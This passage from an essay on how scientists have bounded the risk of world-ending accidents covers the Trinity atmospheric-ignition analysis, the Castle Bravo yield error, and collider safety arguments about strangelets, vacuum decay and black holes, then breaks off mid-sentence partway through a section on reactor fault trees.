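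Bethe also considered the chance that existing theory was wrong. The most likely surprise was a resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react unusually readily. He repeated the calculation with the strongest resonance physically possible, and the result was still many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He pointed out that the energies involved were lower than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, and that extrapolating downwards was much safer than extrapolating upwards. The elements in air and water are also common in stars, and would have burned up there long ago if they reacted easily. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' estimates of the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

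### What the calculation left open

Bethe insisted on a fresh analysis before any test of an improved bomb. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller described a chain reaction in air as impossible in their report's summary, but they were more cautious at the end. There they called it unreasonable to expect that nitrogen fusion could spread, and even less likely that it would spread without limit. Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they allowed that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had considered. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support. They also warned that a fire which stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination.

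They did have some evidence on parts of the problem. Physicists had measured how readily nitrogen reacts when neutrons or alpha particles strike it, and even the highest peaks were about an eighth of a barn, far below the 2 barns the three assumed for nitrogen striking nitrogen. The three also considered hydrogen, because an explosion over the sea could throw up clouds of steam, and found that it added little.

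The missing measurement came in the early 1950s. Wiescher and Langanke describe an accelerator built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to measure fusion between nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, later said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the data. The physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so its supposed worst case had indeed been conservative.

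Wiescher and Langanke also point out a reaction that the original analysis left out. Neutrons from a bomb turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction couldn't have started a fire, because it releases little energy and uses up the neutron, so the analysis was still right that the air wouldn't burn. But it missed a global effect of nuclear tests, which by the 1960s had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

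In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what would have to be different for ignition to occur. They found that the oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium as they contain. Even then, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, equivalent to 400,000 Tsar Bombas. This is more reassuring than simply stating that the danger is negligible, because anyone can see which facts would have to be wrong, and by how much.

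### Compton's "three in one million"

Many accounts give a probability that the Manhattan Project supposedly calculated for the end of the world. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had proved to be more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and looks like a mistake.

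Neither number has any visible basis. Kent found nothing in LA-602 that resembles a probability or could be used to derive one. He asked Bethe about Compton's figure through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations.

Compton may not have said it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he apparently never corrected such a damaging statement. Both could be right if Buck did interview Compton but added passages from the memoir.

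If Compton did say it, he was describing a risk he would have accepted. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

In 1975, the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited the figure in the *Bulletin* to warn of an "ultimate catastrophe". Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." But Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the Oak Ridge measurements and Wood's calculations had raised the physicists' assurance from about one in a million to "one in many trillions".

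Bethe was talking about whether the air could ignite, and Teller about how sure people could be of the answer. Nitrogen either can sustain a fusion reaction in the atmosphere or it can't, so in that sense ignition never had a probability. But anyone relying on the calculation in 1945 still had to consider whether it contained a mistake, and nobody at Los Alamos seems to have estimated how likely that was.

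Wiescher and Langanke think that nobody could have ruled out ignition before Trinity, because there were no experimental data on the relevant reactions. Bethe's argument is more convincing for a bomb of Trinity's size. It didn't depend on knowing how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they touch, because at a million degrees they almost never get that close. The missing data mattered more for hydrogen bombs, which release hundreds or thousands of times as much energy.

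### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made a much worse prediction eight years after LA-602. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. A contributor to the online physics discussion *H-BOMB ''castle bravo''* puts the estimate at 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. If that is right, the actual yield was nearly twice the top of the range. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

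The usual explanation is that the designers forgot about lithium-7. The bomb's fuel combined deuterium with lithium, which has two stable forms. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, and tritium fuses very readily with deuterium. In the usual story, the designers counted on the lithium-6 and treated the lithium-7 as almost inert. But deuterium and tritium release a neutron of about 14 MeV when they fuse, and a neutron that fast can break up lithium-7:

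$$n + {}^{7}\text{Li} \rightarrow {}^{3}\text{H} + {}^{4}\text{He} + n'.$$

The products are tritium, helium and a slower neutron ($n'$), which can make more tritium from lithium-6. So the supposedly inert part of the fuel turns into extra fuel.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show why people found this convincing. A Los Alamos paper published on the day of the test estimated the cross-section for one form of the reaction at 50 millibarns (thousandths of a barn). By July the laboratory's estimate for tritium production was 325 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302. The designers had known very little about lithium-7, and their colleagues corrected the figure within months of the accident.

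Even so, Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, say the explanation is false. When they and their colleagues recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, they found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. They asked the rival laboratory at Livermore for an independent check, and Peter Rambo of Livermore got similar results. The detailed calculation is in an internal Los Alamos report, so outsiders can't easily examine it, but agreement between two laboratories using separate codes is much better evidence than an explanation that merely fits the facts. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure. They add that the real reason may never be fully understood.

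This is more troubling than the familiar version, because a careful reviewer might catch a missing reaction. The weapon's own designers got the answer wrong by more than a factor of two, and seventy years later their successors still can't explain the error, even though they know the test result.

### A ceiling and a forecast

The Bravo designers were trying to predict the size of an explosion, so they needed their best estimate of every quantity, and a serious error in any important one would make the prediction wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to find out which of two rates was larger. They could replace each doubtful number with a more dangerous value and see whether the conclusion changed.

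The reaction between deuterium and tritium shows how much this protected them. Physicists measured it between 1943 and 1946, and Chadwick and colleagues report that its cross-section was about a hundred times that of deuterium with deuterium. One of the experimenters recalled that for a time Bethe didn't believe the early results. A best guess about nitrogen could have been just as wrong, but the 2 barns in LA-602 was close to an upper limit. Nuclei as light and slow as those of deuterium and tritium can react strongly when they are well short of touching, because their quantum wavelengths are larger than they are. Nitrogen nuclei at 10 MeV have to touch to react, because their wavelengths are much smaller than they are.

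Worst-case assumptions would not have been enough without a wide margin. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of about 2.3, would exceed a safety factor of 1.6. If a bomb could have heated a large volume of air to 10 MeV, the test should have waited for the Oak Ridge measurements. But at the temperatures a bomb can produce, the shortfall is a factor like Bethe's $10^{26}$, so an error of that size would not matter.

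A safety margin protects against wrong numbers much better than against a process that nobody has thought of. Percy Bridgman, an expert on high-pressure physics, raised this problem with Bethe in March 1946, before the underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen in conditions so far beyond experience. Bethe's comparison with stars is a partial answer, because stars contain the same elements, and an unknown reaction would show up in them if it occurred at their temperatures. The comparison is much weaker evidence about 10 MeV, which is thousands of times hotter.

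The people planning Castle Bravo could also have used an upper limit. They needed a forecast of the yield to judge the design, but to decide how far away people should be, they could have calculated the largest yield the bomb's materials could possibly produce. Conservation of energy sets that limit even if every detail of the forecast is wrong. Using it would have meant a larger danger zone, and if the bomb had performed as expected, the extra evacuations would have looked like a false alarm.

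## Particle colliders: limits drawn from nature, and the chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe supported his calculation about the atmosphere by pointing to the stars, which contain the same elements as air and haven't burned them up. Half a century later, particle physicists relied much more heavily on evidence from nature. A collider accelerates particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with matter at similar energies for billions of years.

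The question became public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Someone wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether the machine might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it wouldn't, but he mentioned another hypothetical disaster and compared it to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Newspapers reported the exchange, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

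### Three ways to destroy the Earth

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possible events:

- Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If a collision knocked a tiny region into a lower state, a bubble of the new vacuum would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists call this vacuum decay.
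- Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Clumps that also contain strange quarks, called strangelets, might be more stable than nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and absorb them, and might keep growing until it had converted the whole planet.
- A microscopic black hole that failed to evaporate might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

In each case a single event would cause the full disaster, and that event might require more energy than weaker machines reach. The lack of harm from earlier experiments was therefore limited evidence that a more powerful collider would be safe. One experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had already recorded as many collisions between lead nuclei as RHIC would produce between gold nuclei in 100 years, but at about a twelfth of the energy.

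### Counting nature's collisions

In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many cosmic rays had collided with each other in the part of the universe from which a vacuum bubble could have reached us by now. Jaffe and colleagues updated the figure to about $10^{47}$ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy. RHIC would produce about $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions in ten years. If each collision had a probability much above $10^{-47}$ of starting vacuum decay, a bubble should have reached us already, so the limit for ten years of RHIC is about

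$$2\times10^{11} \times 10^{-47} = 2\times10^{-36}.$$

That limit is for iron. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer among cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are $10^{10}$ times rarer, and the limit rises to $2\times10^{-26}$.

Physicists later applied the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine, which mainly collides protons. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary proton uses most of its energy to push the debris forward. To match a head-on collision of total energy $E_c$, it needs an energy of about

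$$E = \frac{E_c^2}{2m_pc^2},$$

where $m_pc^2$ is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. For the LHC's 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), this comes to about $10^{17}$ electronvolts. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than $3\times10^{22}$ cosmic rays with at least this energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Nature has therefore carried out the LHC's whole planned programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

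### Why a slow product matters

The forward push also weakens the comparison between cosmic rays and colliders. Anything a cosmic ray creates on the Moon flies off at nearly the speed of light, but a collider could create something almost at rest because its beams meet head-on. In the same way, wreckage slides down the road when a car hits a parked car, but stays where it is when two identical cars collide head-on at the same speed.

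This matters a great deal for a strangelet, though not for a vacuum bubble. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) reasoned in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a strangelet would be about as fragile as a nucleus. A fast one would almost certainly break up in the lunar rock, while one moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light might survive, come to rest and start absorbing nuclei. The Moon's survival might therefore be no evidence about RHIC's safety.

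To repair the argument, they looked for natural collisions more like RHIC's and found them in space, where two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet head-on. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until it collapsed to form a new star. They would then convert the star to strange matter, releasing at least as much energy as a supernova. If $p$ is the probability that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet, a typical star would contain about $10^{16}p$ of them. A galaxy like ours has about $2.5\times10^{10}$ stars and is about $10^{10}$ years old, so strangelets would destroy

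$$\frac{2.5\times10^{10} \times 10^{16}p}{10^{10}\ \text{years}} = 2.5\times10^{16}\,p \ \text{stars a year}.$$

Astronomers observe at most about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. So $p$ must be below about $10^{-19}$, which limits the risk from ten years of RHIC to $2\times10^{-8}$, or 2 in 100 million.

Jaffe and colleagues still used the Moon but changed the assumption about speed, supposing that collisions make strangelets with a range of speeds, so that a few are slow enough to survive even there. To be cautious, they assumed that a strangelet was a million times less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC. The limit then depends on which natural collisions we accept as similar to RHIC's.

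| Natural collisions treated as equivalent | Limit for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, at that lower energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | no limit |

They took the strongest limit very seriously, because theory suggests that strangelets would be easier to make at lower energies. But the collisions most like RHIC's are too rare to give any limit, so a strong limit has to rely on less similar collisions and on theory about which differences are unimportant.

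Each limit covers some cases that the other misses. The lunar limit fails if collisions produce only strangelets that move with the debris as a whole, since those would all be moving fast relative to the Moon. The supernova limit fails if strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before a star can form, because one made at RHIC would still have time to reach solid matter. A strangelet with both properties would escape both limits. The revised Brookhaven review accepts that observation alone gives no completely satisfactory limit. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) describes this as a considerable shift of ground.

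Jaffe and colleagues argued mainly from theory. For a catastrophe, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, tiny lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to reach ordinary matter, their most stable charge would have to be negative, and a collision would have to make one. They thought each of these unlikely, especially the last, since strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot.

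They also made a rough estimate from measurements of how often heavier nuclei form in collisions. Each additional proton or neutron reduces the probability by a factor of about 50, and each strange quark by perhaps another 5. A dangerous strangelet might contain the equivalent of 20 protons and neutrons, with 22 strange quarks. If we start from a two-particle nucleus, which forms in almost every collision, the probability is about

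$$0.02^{18} \times 0.2^{22} \approx 10^{-46}$$

per collision, or $2\times10^{-35}$ for ten years of RHIC. This extends the measured pattern a long way, although the estimate errs towards danger by assuming that such a clump would always rearrange itself into strange matter.

### Is 2 in 100 million small?

Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. In that time RHIC would produce $10^{19}$ collisions, so at a probability of $10^{-19}$ per collision we would expect about one killer strangelet.

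The Brookhaven physicists made a similar mistake. In the first version of their review, they said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase, tightened the limits to those in the table and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven was still directing readers to that version on its website in April 2003.

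In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how good physicists could have gone so wrong. If RHIC were almost certain to make a killer strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of escaping them all would be $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is effectively zero. That looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the risk at RHIC is 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon falls to one, and the chance of escape is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The Moon's survival rules out a near-certain disaster at RHIC but is hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk. (For 95% confidence, the lunar limits should be about three times higher, by the same rule as for trials without a failure.)

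Kent agreed that these figures were bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk might well be zero. He asked whether a bound could be reassuring by itself, and suggested testing this by imagining that the risk is as high as the bound allows and asking whether we would still go ahead. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of $2\times10^{-8}$ means 120 expected deaths, and the weakest numerical limit in the table allows 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

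Safety regulators set limits that depend on how many people an accident would kill, although De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the world's population. British rules for nuclear waste set a target yearly risk of less than one in a million for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent calculated that the same standard, applied to everyone on Earth, would require a risk of well under $10^{-15}$ a year, even ignoring future generations.

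Some physicists and administrators suggested that a collider would be acceptable if it was less dangerous than giant asteroids, which might have around a one-in-a-billion chance of threatening human survival each year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent couldn't justify this on the grounds that everyone dies eventually. He took more seriously the objection that he had ignored the benefits of research, which might one day save many lives. But that objection could at most show that the risk was worth taking, and the physicists had told the public that the risk was negligible.

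Kent deliberately set aside the theoretical arguments. If the estimate of $2\times10^{-35}$ is anywhere near right, the expected deaths are negligible by any standard. His criticism therefore shows that the case for RHIC depended on how far people could trust the theory.

### Evidence from survivors

The limit on vacuum decay had a different flaw, although it looked by far the safest. Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that nobody can observe a universe in which their own planet has been destroyed. Suppose vacuum decay typically sterilizes a region every 10,000 years. A few regions would escape for billions of years by luck, and everyone who looked back on a long history would be living in one of them. Our survival alone therefore can't show that such events are rare.

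For strangelets and black holes, we can mostly avoid the problem by looking at bodies whose destruction would have left us alive, such as other planets and distant old stars. Dar and colleagues had already done this with supernovae. This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and would reach us as soon as we could see it.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the average time before decay reaches a given region is $\tau$, the share of regions still intact after a time $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$. If $\tau$ were short, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, and we would be very unusual to live on one that formed so late. From an estimate of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that $\tau$ is more than 1.1 billion years.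 They combined this with the Brookhaven review's figure that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, and arrived at an upper limit of $10^{-12}$ a year on the risk from accelerators.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (Kent, 2005) objects that we usually can't infer how often such catastrophes happen from the Earth's formation date. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years no matter when it formed. The reasoning works only for a danger that could also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay could do that, whereas an asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay.

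Nature has produced vastly more than 1,000 times as many collisions as RHIC in the region that matters for vacuum decay, so the corrected limit on that danger is still extremely low. By a rough calculation, correcting the flaw raised the limit only about tenfold.

Kent's other complaint is more damaging to the general figure of $10^{-12}$. Under the Brookhaven group's more cautious assumptions, nature would trigger strangelet disasters only about ten times as often as RHIC, not 1,000 times, so the limit would be about $10^{-10}$ a year. To claim $10^{-12}$, someone would have to show that those cautious assumptions are very unlikely to be right, and nobody had done so.

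### When the safety argument may be mistaken

Ord and colleagues turned this kind of complaint into a general formula. Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the argument for safety is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A).$$

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

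$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

A safety report supplies only $P(X|A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9}\times0.999 + 10^{-3}\times10^{-3} \approx 1.001\times10^{-6}.$$

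The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. A report can't remove that part of the risk by declaring the catastrophe impossible, because doing so only sets the first term to zero.

Correcting a flaw in the report could greatly raise a risk estimate of one in a billion, but could lower it by at most one in a billion. If the estimate were 10%, a flaw could just as easily mean that it was too high.

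Ord and colleagues divided the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model that applies the theory may leave out something important. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If we write $T$, $M$ and $C$ for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation,

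$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M|T)\,P(C).$$

The paper on how often confident arguments fail used Castle Bravo as its main example of a bad model, and attributed the error to neglecting lithium-7. Los Alamos has since rejected that explanation, so the paper's account is probably wrong.

Their evidence on error rates comes from many fields. Journals in a large medical database had retracted only about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Dar and colleagues needed around 30 steps to reach their limit. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is far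 larger than the limit.

These figures measure how often people make mistakes, but most mistakes wouldn't hide a catastrophe. Kent's critique gave one of the Brookhaven limits at twice its correct value until 2015, and correcting it changed none of his conclusions. But experts can all miss a serious mistake. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports that one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test in 2007. Its designers and four engineering reviews had all overlooked what the director of the laboratory that built it called a "very simple balance of forces".

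### If the argument fails, how likely is the disaster?

The hardest number to choose is $P(X|\text{not }A)$. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula must be below $1.5\times10^{-7}$. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought claiming a probability that low without a substantial argument would be overly bold.

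This seems too pessimistic. When a safety argument fails, we go back to whatever we had reason to believe without it; we don't learn that the danger is real. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about the cosmic-ray limits, where the loopholes, even if real, would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. But people still have to decide how likely the danger was to begin with, and they may disagree, as Thorstad and Chappell did.

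The total depends heavily on the probability of disaster given a flaw. If that probability is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example drops from about 1 in a million to 2 in a billion, only twice the report's own figure. Anyone who uses the formula has to defend a value for this probability, but the formula doesn't help them find one.

One objection is that the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can be completely certain that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered, in line with Hansson's symmetry test, that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as risky. This answer doesn't rule out the danger from strangelets, because physicists can describe how a strangelet might consume the Earth but have no comparable account of how leaving RHIC switched off might do so.

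The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that we should take safety reports at face value. The risk in their example is then

$$0.9\times10^{-9} + 0.1\times10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7},$$

which is still about a hundred times the report's figure. This is a good answer to someone with general doubts about the method. It won't persuade someone who accepts the formula but thinks that 1 in 1,000 was far too high for the chance of disaster given a flaw, since that person never accepted one in a million as the alternative.

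### Arguments in layers

A better way to deal with a possible flaw is to add another argument that doesn't share it. The debate about black holes shows why. In 1999 the Brookhaven physicists calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak to make a black hole by a factor of at least $10^{22}$, and they expected no foreseeable collider to come close. Two years later, two groups of theorists showed that if space has extra dimensions, gravity could become strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make black holes. CERN's next safety report, in 2003, relied on Hawking radiation, which should make small black holes evaporate almost instantly. But nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the subject questioned whether it existed.

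Johnson sees a pattern of physicists reaching confident conclusions, then replacing them when new theory undermined them. The criticism is fair, and the 1999 forecast is a clear example of theory failure. But a failed safety argument does not by itself imply a disaster. The discovery meant that the LHC might make black holes, which would still have had to be stable, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly to cause one.

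Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built a case in which each argument takes over if the one before it fails:

1. Black holes made at the LHC should decay in something like $10^{-27}$ seconds. This follows from a basic principle of quantum mechanics, that anything quarks can combine to make can also break up into ordinary particles, and doesn't depend on the details of Hawking's derivation.
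2. If they don't decay, most of them should carry an electric charge, because the quarks that form them do. Matter slows charged objects efficiently, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays made. Both bodies have survived. The usual process that could remove the charge is closely related to Hawking radiation, so it would be odd for one to work without the other.
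3. If they are both stable and neutral, their growth depends on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, they would grow too slowly to harm the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even fast, neutral ones. Astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

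The two ranges in the last step overlap, so every distance falls within at least one of them, and this would still be true if either figure were wrong by a factor of ten. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate inside the Earth and the slowest inside the stars. If space and time had six dimensions in total, for example, a black hole might consume the Earth in tens of thousands of years, but then black holes should already have destroyed the old white dwarfs we observe.

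If each of three arguments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, all three would fail only once in a billion times. But they aren't fully independent. The first two draw on related quantum theory, and the same two people put the whole case together. Suppose, to use invented figures, that when the first argument fails the second has a 10% chance of failing too, and that the third then has the same chance. All three would fail with probability

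$$10^{-3}\times0.1\times0.1 = 10^{-5}.$$

If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when all the arguments fail, the risk is $10^{-8}$, a hundred times lower than with one argument. That would still mean 65 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion. Getting below Kent's standard would require either more nearly independent arguments or good reasons to think a disaster would be very unlikely even without them.

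Different reviewers would also help. Four of the five LHC reviewers, including Mangano and John Ellis, worked in CERN's theory division. Ellis later told *Physics World* that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". Ord and colleagues suggested having a separate team argue that the experiment is dangerous. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga more or less took on that role uninvited, and Johnson says that Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points.

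The LHC has since run for years without causing any of the three disasters, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave.

### The next collider

Limits drawn from nature get weaker as colliders get more powerful, because very energetic cosmic rays are rare. Dar and colleagues calculated that their supernova method would give a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller for collisions between lead nuclei at the LHC than for RHIC. The upper limit on the chance of disaster over ten years would then be only about 1 in 1,000. By 2008 physicists had a better argument, based on results from RHIC. Ellis and colleagues reported that the particles RHIC produced fitted a simple model of a hot gas, and that this model predicted even fewer strangelets at the LHC. RHIC therefore provided useful component evidence for the LHC, but physicists had to accept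 the risk of running RHIC to get it.

CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider would eventually collide protons at 80 to 90 TeV in a tunnel about 90 kilometres long, according to *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026). To match these collisions, a cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton would need nearly 40 times as much energy as one that matches the LHC. Cosmic rays with that much energy are a few thousand times rarer, and the new machine would also produce about 20 times as many collisions as the LHC. By a rough estimate, cosmic rays have carried out the equivalent of the new collider's whole programme only a few times on Earth, compared with 100,000 times for the LHC's. On the Sun, they have done so tens of thousands of times. For vacuum decay, the margin is still very large, since Hut and Rees found that cosmic rays have often collided in space at energies above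 100 million TeV.

Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the LHC black hole analysis for a 100 TeV collider and included some new ways that stars might acquire black holes. They excluded stable black holes with an electric charge. For neutral ones, they found that the Earth would outlast the Solar System's natural lifetime if there are more than six dimensions, and they used white dwarfs and neutron stars to constrain the other cases. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) still cites this as the safety study for such a machine.

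The safety plan in CERN's *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) covers ordinary hazards to staff and neighbours, and it concentrates on the electron collider that would occupy the tunnel first. After RHIC, Kent recommended agreeing on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and having people with no stake in it help check whether the arguments meet that standard. The proton collider is decades away, so there is time to do both.

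## Reactor accidents: estimating failures too rare to observe

Estimates of nuclear accident risk can be compared with a record of actual accidents, unlike safety reports on colliders, where the feared disaster would leave no one to record it. In 1975, when the United States had about 50 large reactors, a team of engineers estimated how often a reactor core would melt. The world has since run hundreds of reactors for decades, and several cores have melted.

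### Why nobody could measure the risk

In the early 1970s, some calculations put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg wrote that checking this directly would mean building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even then we would expect only one accident. He called such questions of fact, which scientists can state clearly but can't answer, trans-scientific.

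Weinberg distrusted the calculated figure, partly because it was so small and partly because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. He wanted scientists to settle whatever they could by their usual methods. For the questions they couldn't settle, he favoured hearings like those of the American licensing boards, where opponents of a reactor could cross-examine its supporters.

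A tiny probability is much easier to refute than to confirm, though. The world has now accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At one in 10 million per reactor-year, the chance of even one catastrophic accident in that time would be about 1 in 500. There have been two, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design quite unlike American reactors, but the Fukushima reactors were an American design.

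Häfele ruled out trial and error for reactors because he thought every country was too small to absorb the accidents. Engineers could instead put one safety device behind another, which he believed could make the probability of failure as small as they wanted, though never zero. To decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, he proposed "embedding" it, meaning comparing it with natural hazards and the risks of other energy sources.

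Häfele's claim about safety devices is true only if the devices fail independently. If one event can disable them all, adding more may achieve very little.

### Event trees and fault trees

For the first US government study of reactor accidents, in 1957, the investigators asked experts how likely an accident was. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the experts suggested about one in a million per reactor-year, and the investigators warned that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In 1972 the government recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.

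His team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with a system's failure and works backwards to the possible causes.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a cooling pipe leaks once every 100 reactor-years, and that either of two emergency pumps can replace the lost water. The event tree has one path to a melted core, in which the pipe leaks and both pumps fail. The fault tree for each pump might include a motor that doesn't start (0.4% of the time), a valve that sticks (0.3%) and a valve that someone left shut after maintenance (0.3%). Any of these is enough to stop the pump, so we add them, which gives about 1%. Both pumps have to fail before the core melts, so we multiply:

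$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-6} \text{ per reactor-year}.$$

Now suppose that both pumps get their electricity from the same switchboard, which is dead on one occasion in 1,000. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several systems at once. The chance that both pumps are out of action becomes

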